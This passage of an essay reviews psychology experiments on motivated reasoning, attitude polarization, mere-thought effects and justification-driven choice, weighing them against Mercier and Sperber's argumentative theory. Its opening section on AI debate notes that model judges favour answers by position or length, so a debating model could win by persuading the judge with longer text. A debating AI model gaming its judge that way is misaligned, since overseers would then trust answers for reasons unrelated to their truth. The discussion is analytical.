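A model may also argue with itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examined the chains of thought of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They asked themselves questions, switched perspective, and raised and settled disagreements more often than ordinary chatbots did. When the researchers strengthened a smaller model's internal feature associated with conversational surprise (as when someone says "Oh!"), the model became much better at an arithmetic puzzle. Conversational habits also became more common when they trained a model with rewards only for right answers.

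This looks like Vygotsky's idea that private reasoning is internalised conversation. It also suggests that outcome rewards can encourage a model to look for objections, at least on problems where finding them leads to the right answer. But strengthening the feature may have helped because it made the model check its work, as adding "Wait" did in Tsui's experiments, rather than because the checking took the form of a dialogue. The study also used another language model to identify most of the conversational behaviour, and a model may label a passage as two speakers when a person would read it as one speaker having second thoughts.

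The "society" also has no real diversity of starting views, because all the voices come from one model with one set of knowledge. A single model can still consider more than one answer, as a person can, and doing so may reveal a mistake. But none of the voices can add a fact that the model lacks or raise an objection that it would never generate.

### Debates in front of a judge

Some AI safety researchers propose a more adversarial kind of debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person or another model judges which answer is right. The researchers assign the sides, which guarantees disagreement but means that a model may argue for an answer it would otherwise reject. The method relies on the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

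Debate also relies on the judge. Zheng and colleagues showed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that models acting as judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, and some may favour their own answers. A debater that learns to persuade such a judge could win by writing more. The students in the Swiss experiment had a better safeguard, because the person they needed to convince could ask a question, and the researchers later tested everyone's understanding with a new puzzle.

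## Experiments on evidence that people want to believe or reject

Mercier and Sperber claim that people judge other people's arguments fairly. Unwelcome evidence is a hard test of that claim, because it is difficult to accept that you are ill or that a policy you support doesn't work. The students and festival visitors who changed their minds about whether Linda is married probably cared little about the answer.

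### Wanted conclusions need a justification

In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes steer their reasoning towards a particular conclusion. Psychologists argued for years about whether this happens. According to Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions about themselves only because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem likely. No experiment up to then could rule this out.

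Kunda distinguished wanting to be accurate from wanting a particular answer, which she called a directional goal. She mainly argued that people with a directional goal still can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would "persuade a dispassionate observer", and they draw the conclusion only if they find enough support for it. The bias arises when they search their memories. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures. She doesn't notice that she could have made the opposite case from other memories, so she feels she has been objective.

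In a 1990 experiment, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong picked out extraverts and introverts and led some to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was beneficial. But the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, so people's wishes shifted their self-image only within limits. In a related experiment, people who had learned that introversion was desirable were quicker to recall behaving like introverts and slower to recall behaving like extraverts.

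The experimenters decided which trait each person would want to have, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs about themselves. This only partly answers the critics of the 1970s, because what people are told about a trait can also be evidence that they have it. In a similar experiment, Kunda and Sanitioso told students that one of the traits led to academic success. A student who has always had good marks and learns that introverts get good marks has some reason to think she is an introvert.

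### Waiting for good news

In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put some saliva on a test strip and watched to see if it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited a lot longer before accepting the result. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiment.

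Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from a series of cards, and let them stop reading whenever they had made up their minds. The cards strongly suggested that the student was unintelligent. People who liked him kept turning over cards in search of something good, while people who disliked him soon stopped.

In both experiments, people demanded more evidence for the conclusion they didn't want. Dawson and colleagues describe the same asymmetry as a contrast between asking "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

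In a later version of the saliva test, the experimenters asked participants whether anything in their medical history could have affected the result. Participants who got bad news listed more such events, and those who listed more events had a lower opinion of the test. Mercier and Sperber point out that this is more than wishful thinking, because these people looked for reasons to doubt the test strip instead of just ignoring it, as a wishful thinker would.

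But most people who feel well have good reason to think they are well. If they have been told that green means healthy, they expect the strip to turn green, and when it doesn't, they may reasonably suspect it is slow or faulty. They would do the same even if they didn't care about the result.

### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known experiment on unwelcome evidence has the same problem. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested whether people with opposite opinions would come closer together after reading the same mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against.

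Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't. One method compared murder rates in states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so neither side had the better method overall. For each study, students first saw a card with only the result and reported whether it had changed their opinion. They then read the details, along with criticisms of the study and the researchers' replies, rated how well the researchers had done the study, and reported again whether their opinion had changed.

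Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe a repeat of this experiment with 118 people online in 2014. The appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* gives both sets of results:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating of the study that found deterrence, minus rating of the other study | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
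| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty after reading everything | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Both sides thought the study they agreed with was better, which Lord and his coauthors called biased assimilation. Both sides also said their views had become more extreme, which is called attitude polarization.

The students' first reactions were more moderate. After seeing only the result of the study that found deterrence, the 1979 opponents of the death penalty reported moving slightly in favour of it, by 0.4 points. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.9 points against it. Supporters showed the same reversal with the study that found no deterrence. This fits Kunda's account well, because people resisted the evidence only after they had read something they could use to argue against it.

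### The Bayesian objection

People can disagree about the quality of the same study without wanting a particular answer. A thermometer that reads 40°C in your kitchen in January is probably wrong. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a surprising result is a reason to doubt the study that produced it, so people who start with different beliefs can judge the same study differently.

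Suppose someone is 80% sure of a hypothesis H, and reads a study that she thinks has a 70% chance of being sound. Sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time. Unsound studies are no better than a coin toss, and get it right 50% of the time. If H is true, the probability that the study will nevertheless report not-H is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22,

and if H is false, it is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

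She is 80% sure of H, so she should expect a report of not-H with probability 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.332. The probability that the study is sound and reports not-H is 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.182. If the study reports not-H, she should therefore put the chance that it is sound at 0.182 / 0.332, or 0.55. If it reports H, the same calculation gives 0.78. Like Lord's students, she rates the study more highly when it agrees with her, and she does so using only her prior belief.

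She should also change her mind about H. Her new probability for it is 0.8 × 0.22 / 0.332, or 0.53. The table adds an opponent, who starts out only 20% sure of H, and someone undecided:

| | Supporter | Undecided | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in H beforehand | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a study reporting H is sound | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Chance that a study reporting not-H is sound | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
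| Belief in H after a study reporting H | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Belief in H after a study reporting not-H | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Belief in H after one of each | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The supporter and the opponent disagree about which study is better, but each study shifts both their beliefs in the same direction. After reading one study for H and one against it, both return to their original beliefs. The quality ratings in Lord's experiment are therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning, and the polarization is much more interesting. It would be even stranger if a supporter became surer of H after reading only the study against it.

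Even polarization need not involve a motive. Suppose the supporter uses her belief in H to rate the two studies at 0.78 and 0.55, then treats these ratings as independent facts about the studies when she revises her belief. She has counted her prior belief twice, and she ends up 87% sure of H instead of 80%. Someone who didn't care about the death penalty could make the same mistake.

Guess and Coppock note that Bayesian models can allow people to move away from the evidence if they have unusual ideas about what it means. For example, someone who believes that a newspaper attacks only policies that are working should become more confident in a policy when the newspaper attacks it. A reader with no such theory should normally move at least a little towards what a study found.

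### Judging whether a conclusion follows

The Bayesian defence works less well for an experiment by Edwards and Smith (*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, 1996). They gave 54 students a short argument for each side of seven issues. For example, one argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death, and another was that it should be kept because an executed murderer can never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it.

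On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with. Later they had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. When they disagreed with the conclusion, they tended to write more, and most of what they wrote was objections. The two exceptions were the death penalty for minors and police checks of drivers' blood alcohol, where students thought the arguments on both sides were fairly weak.

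A prior belief about the death penalty is relevant to judging whether a surprising study is sound, but not to judging whether a conclusion follows from a premise. The students weren't necessarily being unfair, however, because a one-line argument leaves a lot unstated, such as how bad it is to execute an innocent person compared with letting a murderer kill again. Someone who rejects the unstated part will honestly think the argument is weak, and will probably reject the conclusion for the same reason.

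A second experiment by Edwards and Smith casts doubt on a charitable explanation for the longer reading times, that people were sensibly looking hardest for mistakes where they most expected to find them. It compared people with equally extreme opinions who differed in how strongly they felt about the issue, and controlled for how much they knew. When they disagreed with an argument, people with strong feelings wrote more objections but also repeated themselves more, which wouldn't happen in a careful search for mistakes.

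Edwards and Smith say their results conflict with Kunda's model, which they take to predict that people spend as long on welcome arguments as on unwelcome ones. This reading seems too strict, because Kunda explicitly allowed that a directional goal might lead people to think for a longer or shorter time. The results conflict more seriously with Mercier and Sperber's account of logic puzzles, where disbelief seemed to change only the direction of people's reasoning. With arguments about abortion and the death penalty, disbelief apparently also changes how much people reason.

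### How often evidence backfires

Lord's experiment had two serious weaknesses as evidence of polarization. Everyone read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group to rule out the possibility that attitudes became more extreme just from thinking about the subject, which can happen without any new evidence. The students also reported how much their own opinions had changed, and someone asked how a study affected her opinion of the death penalty may instead state her opinion.

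How researchers measure attitude change strongly affects whether they find polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found polarization on the death penalty when people reported their own change. According to the appendix to Guess and Coppock's paper, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. These findings are compatible, since a few people can become more extreme without shifting the average.

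Guess and Coppock dealt with the missing comparison group by randomly assigning people to different evidence in three experiments:

- **Gun control.** They showed 2,122 Americans, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando in 2016, either no evidence or invented graphs linking strict gun laws to lower or higher rates of gun crime. The graphs had little effect on most measures. But evidence against gun laws reduced support for stricter ones by about 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them.
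- **The minimum wage.** 1,169 people watched two videos each. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos against it named a figure about $1.70 lower than supporters who saw one video from each side.
- **The death penalty.** 686 people read updated versions of Lord's studies, in various combinations. People who read two studies that found deterrence believed in it more than people who read two that found the opposite, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents.

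(*Errata*, a later note on the paper, corrects some of the participant numbers and estimates but none of the conclusions.)

Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was tiny. Only 11 of the 24 were statistically significant, but a split of 23 to 1 would be very unlikely if evidence were as likely to backfire as to persuade. Guess and Coppock also looked for backfire in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or strong party loyalties. They found one hint of it, among people who thought gun control was unimportant, but it disappeared once they corrected for the number of groups they had checked.

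Other researchers have reported backfire, including Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who found it in 2010 when they corrected false claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of that experiment on various issues and found backfire in only one. A result about vaccines has held up better. When Nyhan and colleagues corrected a misconception about vaccines, people already wary of vaccination became less willing to be vaccinated, and a second experiment found the same. Backfire seems to happen, but it is rare.

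Averages can't rule out that some people move away from the evidence. If nine people move towards it and one moves away, the average can still move towards it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this, and checked whether opinions became more spread out, as they would if some people were moving the wrong way. Opinions mostly didn't spread out in the death penalty experiment. They sometimes did in the minimum wage experiment, but that could also mean that the videos persuaded some people more than others.

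### Separating wishes from beliefs

If people rarely move away from the evidence, researchers need a subtler way to detect a motive. This is hard because people mostly want to be right, so they want to believe what they already believe. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made this point about political research in 2020. When experimenters reverse a study's conclusion, they change how welcome it is to a Democrat, but also how well it fits with the Democrat's other beliefs.

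The economist Michael Thaler found a solution. As the middle column of the table above illustrates, someone who thinks H is exactly as likely as not should give a study the same chance of being sound whichever way it comes out. Thaler therefore asked people factual questions with numerical answers, on politically charged subjects such as crime, and had them give the number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their number. It came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to say how likely it was to be the truthful one. Given the numbers they had chosen, they had no reason to find "higher" more believable than "lower", but they still put more trust in messages that suited their political party.

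Thaler's design gives better evidence of a motive than Lord's ratings, because prior belief shouldn't affect the results. That depends on people reporting their beliefs accurately in their first guesses. A Republican who says 50 but thinks the answer is probably higher would trust "higher" through ordinary Bayesian reasoning, because it fits what she already believes.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented, which they call belief perseverance. In 2008, Corey Guenther and Mark Alicke gave people a simple perceptual task, described it as a test of "mental acuity", and told them that they had done well or badly. A few minutes later, the researchers revealed that the feedback was false. People who had been told they did well still thought rather highly of their performance, while those who had been told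 they did badly took the correction fully into account and recovered their good opinion of themselves.

Participants dropped the false criticism more readily than the false praise, which we wouldn't expect if belief perseverance were just inertia. But most of them probably thought they were reasonably sharp, so the praise also fitted their prior beliefs better. That could explain why they were quick to drop the criticism, but it doesn't justify continuing to believe praise they knew was invented.

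### Whether unfair ratings count against the theory

Mercier and Sperber think that people in these experiments are preparing to defend their opinions. If people can't find good arguments, they may retreat to a position that is easier to defend. This explains why people need a justification for conclusions they want to believe, and why Kunda's subjects tried to build a case that would satisfy an impartial observer. Kunda's own explanation is that people like to feel objective, but that doesn't explain why they care about feeling objective.

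Lord's experiment is harder for Mercier and Sperber to explain, because it seems to show people judging other people's arguments unfairly. They reply that Lord's students already had an opinion and treated the task as an opportunity to produce arguments for it, instead of really evaluating the studies. They explain the longer reading times similarly, saying that people usually need a justification for rejecting a claim but not for accepting one.

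Edwards and Smith had considered that last explanation and doubted it. Their students rated arguments rather than accepting or rejecting them, and did so before anyone asked them to write down their thoughts. This isn't decisive, because Mercier and Sperber think people prepare their defences without being asked. But their reply is hard to test, because if every unfair evaluation counts as argument production, no experiment could show that evaluation is biased.

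One way to avoid this problem is to measure what people believe afterwards instead of how they rate the arguments. The theory requires that listeners gain something from listening, and a listener who complains about an argument but is still influenced by it has gained something. By this measure, Guess and Coppock's results support Mercier and Sperber, especially the death penalty experiment, in which opponents and supporters learned roughly the same amount from the same studies. The results are evidence against the kind of deep bias that Mercier and Sperber agree would refute their theory.

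But they don't show that people are fair. The supporter in the worked example should drop from 0.80 to 0.53 after reading a contrary study. If she drops only to 0.75, she has moved in the right direction but given the study far too little weight. Experimenters could detect this only if they knew how reliable each participant thought such studies were before seeing the result, and Guess and Coppock didn't ask.

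Knowledge may also make the bias worse. Mercier and Sperber cite a 2006 study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which political attitudes polarized most among people who knew most about politics, presumably because they could think of more objections. This is a problem for the classical view, on which knowing more should help people reach the truth. Guess and Coppock didn't compare people by how much they knew, so their results don't settle whether knowledge has this effect.

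The saliva test fits the argumentative theory least well. Mercier and Sperber say that the test puts people's health in question, so that their health becomes something to argue about. But the participants had no apparent need to persuade anyone. People who hope they aren't ill have an obvious reason to keep watching the strip, even if they never intend to discuss the result.

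## Experiments on thinking without a challenger

The views of the students in Lord's death-penalty experiment may have become more extreme partly just from thinking about the subject. Psychologists call this the mere-thought effect. Mercier and Sperber think it happens because people use the time to work out how to defend their initial attitude, and nobody is there to challenge their arguments.

### Ninety seconds of thought

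In 1973 Sadler and Tesser played people a recording of someone who seemed either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Some participants then thought about this person, while others did a distracting task. Those who had thought about the person gave more extreme opinions, whether favorable or unfavorable. They also listed more thoughts that matched their attitude than the distracted group did, but both groups listed equally many thoughts that went against it.

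Two years later, Tesser and Conlee had people think for between 30 seconds and three minutes, and found that the longer they thought, the more likely their attitudes were to become more extreme. This happened with attitudes toward political issues and news photographs as well as toward people.

Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, tried to find out what people do when they have time to think. They gave 64 students descriptions of imaginary people, each made up of four or eight adjectives. The students rated how much they liked each person, spent 90 seconds either thinking about that person or answering general knowledge questions, and then gave a second rating. After thinking, 52% of the ratings became more extreme, compared with 39% after the questions.

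The difference came almost entirely from the four-adjective descriptions. Tesser and Cowan had predicted this. Someone who hears that a person is kind may infer that the person is also generous and like them more. The more traits people already know about, the harder it is to infer new ones that fit.

The effect was small. On a 15-point scale, the average rating with four adjectives moved about half a point away from neutral after thinking, and about a third of a point back towards neutral after the distraction. So part of the gap came from distracted people becoming more moderate. The students' lists of thoughts didn't differ between the two conditions, unlike in Sadler and Tesser's experiment. Tesser and Cowan blamed the lack of a time limit, which let people think of new things while they wrote. They may be right, but without a difference between the lists, their experiment provides only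 indirect evidence that people had added new thoughts.

### Knowledge, reality checks and commitment

According to Mercier and Sperber, who cite a 1977 study by Tesser and Leone, thinking makes people more extreme only if they know something about the subject. Shorter descriptions of a person nevertheless produce a stronger effect, probably because two kinds of knowledge are involved. General knowledge, such as a belief that kind people are usually generous, helps people think of more to add, while facts about the particular person limit what they can add. The effect should therefore be strongest in, for example, someone who has many opinions about lawyers but barely knows the particular lawyer.

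In 1976 Tesser found that attitudes polarized far less when the object people were thinking about was in front of them. If you dislike a lamp in the next room, you can keep imagining it as uglier, but this is harder while you are looking at it.

People can't always choose what they think about. Tesser and Johnson (1974), in *Dependence and thought as determinants of interpersonal hostility*, expected people who depended on someone they disliked to think about that person more, and so to dislike them more. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that they would come to dislike the person less, because people adjust their attitudes to make an uncomfortable situation easier to bear. The results didn't fully match either prediction but were closer to the first.

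Mercier and Sperber cite experiments by Millar and Tesser (1986) and by Lambert and colleagues (1996) in which thinking polarized people much more when they had already committed to an opinion. The argumentative theory predicts this, since someone who has taken a position is more likely to have to defend it. But people may also want to feel that they were right, and Frankish's suggestion that people collect arguments to strengthen their own resolve would explain the result equally well.

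The clearest evidence that arguments matter comes from experiments in which people wrote short essays, including one by Chaiken and Yates in 1985. The participants' attitudes became more extreme, and the shift correlated with the number and direction of the arguments they wrote. Mercier and Sperber conclude that reasoning contributes to polarization and may be its main cause. But a correlation doesn't establish this, because people whose attitudes were already hardening may have written more one-sided essays. People also usually write essays for a reader, so the results may not show what they do when they are just thinking.

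### Confidence in one's own thoughts

Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, found that people given too much time to think had difficulty coming up with more thoughts, and their attitudes became less extreme. This should not happen if people become more extreme just by accumulating arguments. In the experiments, attitudes also depended on how confident people were in their thoughts. Someone who easily thinks of four good things about a politician may become less sure of her while struggling to think of a tenth.

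This explanation competes with the one based on the number of thoughts, but it is compatible with the argumentative theory. Mercier and Sperber expect people who struggle to find another argument to retreat a little, because they have learned that their position may be hard to defend.

Thinking alone isn't always one-sided. Clarkson, Valente and colleagues found in *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information* (2013) that people who feared being wrong spent more time on thoughts that contradicted their attitude. Whether they then became more moderate or more extreme depended on how confident they were in their thoughts.

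Even defending an opinion doesn't always make it more extreme. Abeywickrama (2020), in *Pro-attitudinal advocacy, depolarization, and communicative intentions*, asked 1,946 people across seven studies to justify their views online on issues such as migration and climate change. People who had little confidence in their case tended to become more moderate, as did people who gave practical rather than moral justifications. But the people who lacked confidence may have been about to change their minds anyway. Abeywickrama also acknowledges that the studies of moral and practical arguments had no control condition and could not establish causes.

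### Repeating an opinion

Thinking about something usually involves repeating your opinion of it to yourself, and repetition alone may strengthen that opinion. In *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity* (Downing, Judd and Brauer, 1992), students answered questions about issues such as nuclear power between zero and five times, then rated how strongly they supported or opposed each one. Some students answered the early questions by choosing between two words, such as "good" and "bad". The more often they had done this, the more extreme their final ratings were. The effect did not appear among students who had given their early answers on a nine-point scale, perhaps because they remembered roughly which number they had chosen.

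In a second experiment, 61 students had nine seconds to say aloud how they felt about an issue each time it appeared on a screen. Their final ratings averaged 9.1 points from the middle of the scale for issues they had spoken about five times, and 8.0 for issues they hadn't spoken about. They also seemed to give less justification each time an issue reappeared, though the trend was not quite significant. If people were becoming more extreme because they kept finding new arguments, you would expect them to give more justification each time, unless they didn't say the new arguments aloud.

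Repetition can affect attitudes even towards things that nobody argues about. In the six experiments of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, people's liking for letters, made-up words and abstract images increased more with repeated exposure when people also rehearsed the items mentally. This alone wouldn't explain why people come to dislike an unpleasant person more, but Downing and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated exposure to something people already disliked made them dislike it more.

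### Groups that already agree

Groups without a dissenter also become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. In 1961 Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person who had to choose between a safe option and a risky one with a better possible outcome. They recommended more risk after discussing the problem in a group. Later work showed that discussion strengthens whichever way the group was already leaning, which isn't always towards risk. For example, Moscovici and Zavalloni found in 1969 that French students, who already liked de Gaulle and disliked Americans, felt more strongly about both after discussing them. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, say that more than 200 studies have found group polarization.

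Persuasive arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, explains this by what group members learn from each other. Every issue has a pool of possible arguments, and each person knows only some of them. People mostly mention arguments for the side they favour, so when a group leans one way, its members hear new arguments for what they already think.

Suppose five neighbours want the council to close their street to cars. Each has thought of two reasons, and all ten are different. Suppose the strength of a person's opinion is the number of reasons they know for the closure minus the number against it. The table shows what happens when the neighbours share all their reasons, and compares them with two other groups of five.

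| Group | Opinions before | Opinions after |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has two different reasons for | +2 each | +10 each |
| Everyone has the same two reasons for | +2 each | +2 each |
| Three people have two different reasons for, and two people have two different reasons against | +2, +2, +2, −2, −2 | +2 each |

This can happen even if everyone in the first group is reasonable. Each neighbour has heard eight new reasons for the closure and weighed them properly. But if there are also ten equally good reasons against it that nobody in the group has thought of, the neighbours have moved from +2 to +10 when the right answer is 0. A person thinking alone can make the same mistake more slowly by coming up with the extra reasons themselves.

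The second group's attitudes don't shift, because its members tell each other only what they already know. *Novel argumentation and attitude change* (Vinokur and Burnstein, 1978) tested this by having people read sets of valid arguments. The readers' attitudes shifted towards the side with novel arguments rather than the side with obvious ones.

The main rival theory is social comparison. People discover that others agree with them more than they expected, and they move further in the same direction because they want to hold the favored view more strongly than average. Some experiments have found polarization when people learned others' positions without hearing any arguments. Burnstein and Vinokur maintained in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments were a sufficient explanation, against critics who thought both processes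 were involved. Brauer and colleagues found abundant evidence for both.

### Groups that disagree

The two theories make opposite predictions when a group is evenly divided. If people want to outdo others on their own side, the two sides should move apart. If they are learning new arguments, the sides should come together, because each has arguments that the other hasn't heard. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments that tested this with 455 students, and the two sides moved much closer together. Discussion also produced the usual group polarization, but the effect was comparatively small.

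In the third group in the table, both happen at once. The gap between the two sides falls from 4 to 0, while the group's average rises from 0.4 to 2 because the majority brought more arguments. In the experiments, the sides also converged less on popular topics, probably because people had already heard most of the arguments. Disagreement therefore moderates political opinions and helps groups solve puzzles like Wason's, but only if each side has arguments the other hasn't heard.

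### Speaking and listening

In most discussions people both hear arguments and repeat their own, so it is hard to tell which makes them more extreme. To separate the two, Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs, 15 times each, and took turns speaking for up to 30 seconds on an assigned issue, and the listener could not reply.

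Each time a student stated an opinion, their final rating became about 0.09 points more extreme on a scale of 0 to 14 points from neutral, so stating it six times added about half a point. Each additional person they heard from added about 0.21 points, although this just missed statistical significance. Hearing an issue discussed more often had no reliable effect.

Stating an opinion had the strongest effect in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. In a second study, with ordinary discussions, the researchers secretly asked one member of some groups to repeat the others' arguments, and speaking again polarized people more in those groups. Persuasive arguments theory doesn't predict this, because people who hear their own argument repeated hear no new argument. But they learn that someone else thought it worth repeating, which may make them more confident in it, much as Tormala's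 experiments would suggest.

### Reasoning or repetition

Repetition can't explain all of these results. The students who read eight adjectives had the same 90 seconds to repeat their opinions as those who read four, but thinking barely affected them. Having the object in view gives people more exposure to it, but it weakened the effect in Tesser's experiment. Both results make more sense if people become more extreme by adding to what they know, since extra facts and the object itself limit what they can add.

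But adding things isn't necessarily reasoning in Mercier and Sperber's sense. Someone who hears that a person is kind and pictures them as generous has made an intuitive inference, and may not have thought of kindness as a reason for anything. The early experiments on thinking about other people are therefore weak evidence about reasoning. The essays and the experiments with novel arguments are better evidence that reasons can shift attitudes, but the experimenters asked for those arguments or supplied them.

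According to *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (2005), a dissertation on attitude change, earlier research suggests that simply thinking about something polarizes attitudes, whereas analysing the reasons for an attitude tends to moderate it. This is also awkward for the theory, because if reasoning makes people more extreme, asking them for reasons should strengthen the effect. Mercier and Sperber could answer that asking yourself why you feel something is different from building a case for it, but they would need to say beforehand which instructions lead people to do each.

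Comparing thought with distraction also can't test the theory's prediction that expecting an audience matters, because it changes how much people think but not whom they expect to answer to.

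## Experiments on choices made because they are easy to justify

The argumentative theory predicts that reasoning will draw people towards options that are easy to justify, because they may have to defend their decisions as well as their opinions. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) had already proposed, in *Reason-based choice*, that people facing a difficult choice look for reasons, or construct them, to resolve the conflict and to justify the choice "to themselves and to others". For Mercier and Sperber, justifying the choice to others matters most.

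Good options are usually easy to justify, so researchers look for cases where people gain a reason to choose an option without the option getting any better.

### The third beer

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 business students to choose between two six-packs of beer. One cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and the other cost $2.80 and was rated 75. Some students could also choose a third beer that cost more than one of the first two and was no better.

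| Beers on offer | Chose the $1.90 beer | Chose the $2.80 beer |
|---|---|---|
| The original two | 31% | 69% |
| Also a $3.10 beer rated 75 | 19% | 77% |
| Also a $2.20 beer rated 65 | 43% | 55% |

Hardly anyone chose the third beer, but adding it made people more likely to choose the one it resembled. This is the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto introduced in 1982. It breaks a rule of most theories of choice, that adding an option should never make people more likely to choose something that was already available. The students had seen the range of prices and ratings on the market, so they can't have learned much from the third beer.

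Simonson's explanation is that people can disagree about whether ten points of quality are worth 90 cents, but anyone can see that $2.80 is a better price than $3.10 for the same quality. That comparison is a poor reason to reject the $1.90 beer, but it gives people a way to justify choosing the $2.80 one.

He drew three predictions from this. One was that the effect would be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices, and it was. Another was that people would find these choices easier to defend. A separate group of 100 students did judge that choosing an option that clearly beat another would be easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism.

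He also predicted that these choices would involve longer and more difficult deliberation, and asked 21 graduate students to think aloud. One had rated the importance of distance in choosing a supermarket as 10 out of 10, and of variety as 4. The student first chose supermarket A, the nearest. The student then noticed that C was half a mile closer than B and had more variety, and switched to C, although nothing about B made C better than A.

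Overall, the students talked longest when they chose the option that beat another and had not first said which feature mattered more. But Simonson had put the decisions that began with such a statement in a separate group, which probably produced some of the difference, because someone who starts by saying that distance matters most has little left to discuss.

Simonson also predicted that an option would become more popular when it was in the middle of the range, which nobody had yet tested. An option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. However, expecting to justify the choice made no significant difference to this compromise effect in the main study, although it had in a pilot. People thought that others would be less likely to criticise a middle option, but not that it was easier to justify. Some described people who always choose the middle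 as "wishy washy". A wish to avoid criticism explains these results better than a search for arguments does.

### Seeing and tasting the options

Real shoppers rarely choose between options described only by numbers, so Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies to test whether the attraction effect survives more natural conditions. They found it in four of five comparisons when they described the options only with numbers, and in two of five when they added pictures or words. In the other 27 studies, people could see, taste or otherwise directly judge at least one feature of the options, and the effect never appeared.

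In one of these studies, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and 53% chose grape. When the experimenters also offered a watered-down grape drink, only 39% chose the normal grape, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) also got poor results, with only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts.

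Huber and his colleagues replied that the effect can't appear if people already have strong preferences or don't notice that the added option is worse. This may explain some of the failures, but probably not the one in Frederick's experiment on gambles. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. Adding a 28% chance of $30 raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37% when the experimenters wrote the chances as numbers. When they drew the chances as shaded areas on a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. Only one person looking at the wheels chose the $30 gamble, so people evidently noticed that it was worse.

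Mercier and Sperber expect people to rely on reasons mainly when their intuitions are weak. This fits the Kool-Aid result well, since someone who has tasted both flavours knows which one she likes. It fits the wheel result less well, because "the same chance of winning, and $3 more" is just as good a reason when the chance is shown on a wheel as when it is given as a number, and few people have strong intuitions about either. The effect may depend more on how people compare numbers than on how they could defend their choice.

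The attraction effect is real, but much less general than Simonson's beer experiment suggests. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that the added option reliably increased the favoured option's share relative to its rival, but only weakly increased its total share. For example, if a few buyers switch from the $1.90 beer to an unattractive third beer, the $2.80 beer's share rises relative to the $1.90 beer's even if it gains no buyers. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects and concluded that few were realistic, but that the attraction and compromise effects had the best support.

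### Mistakes that animals share

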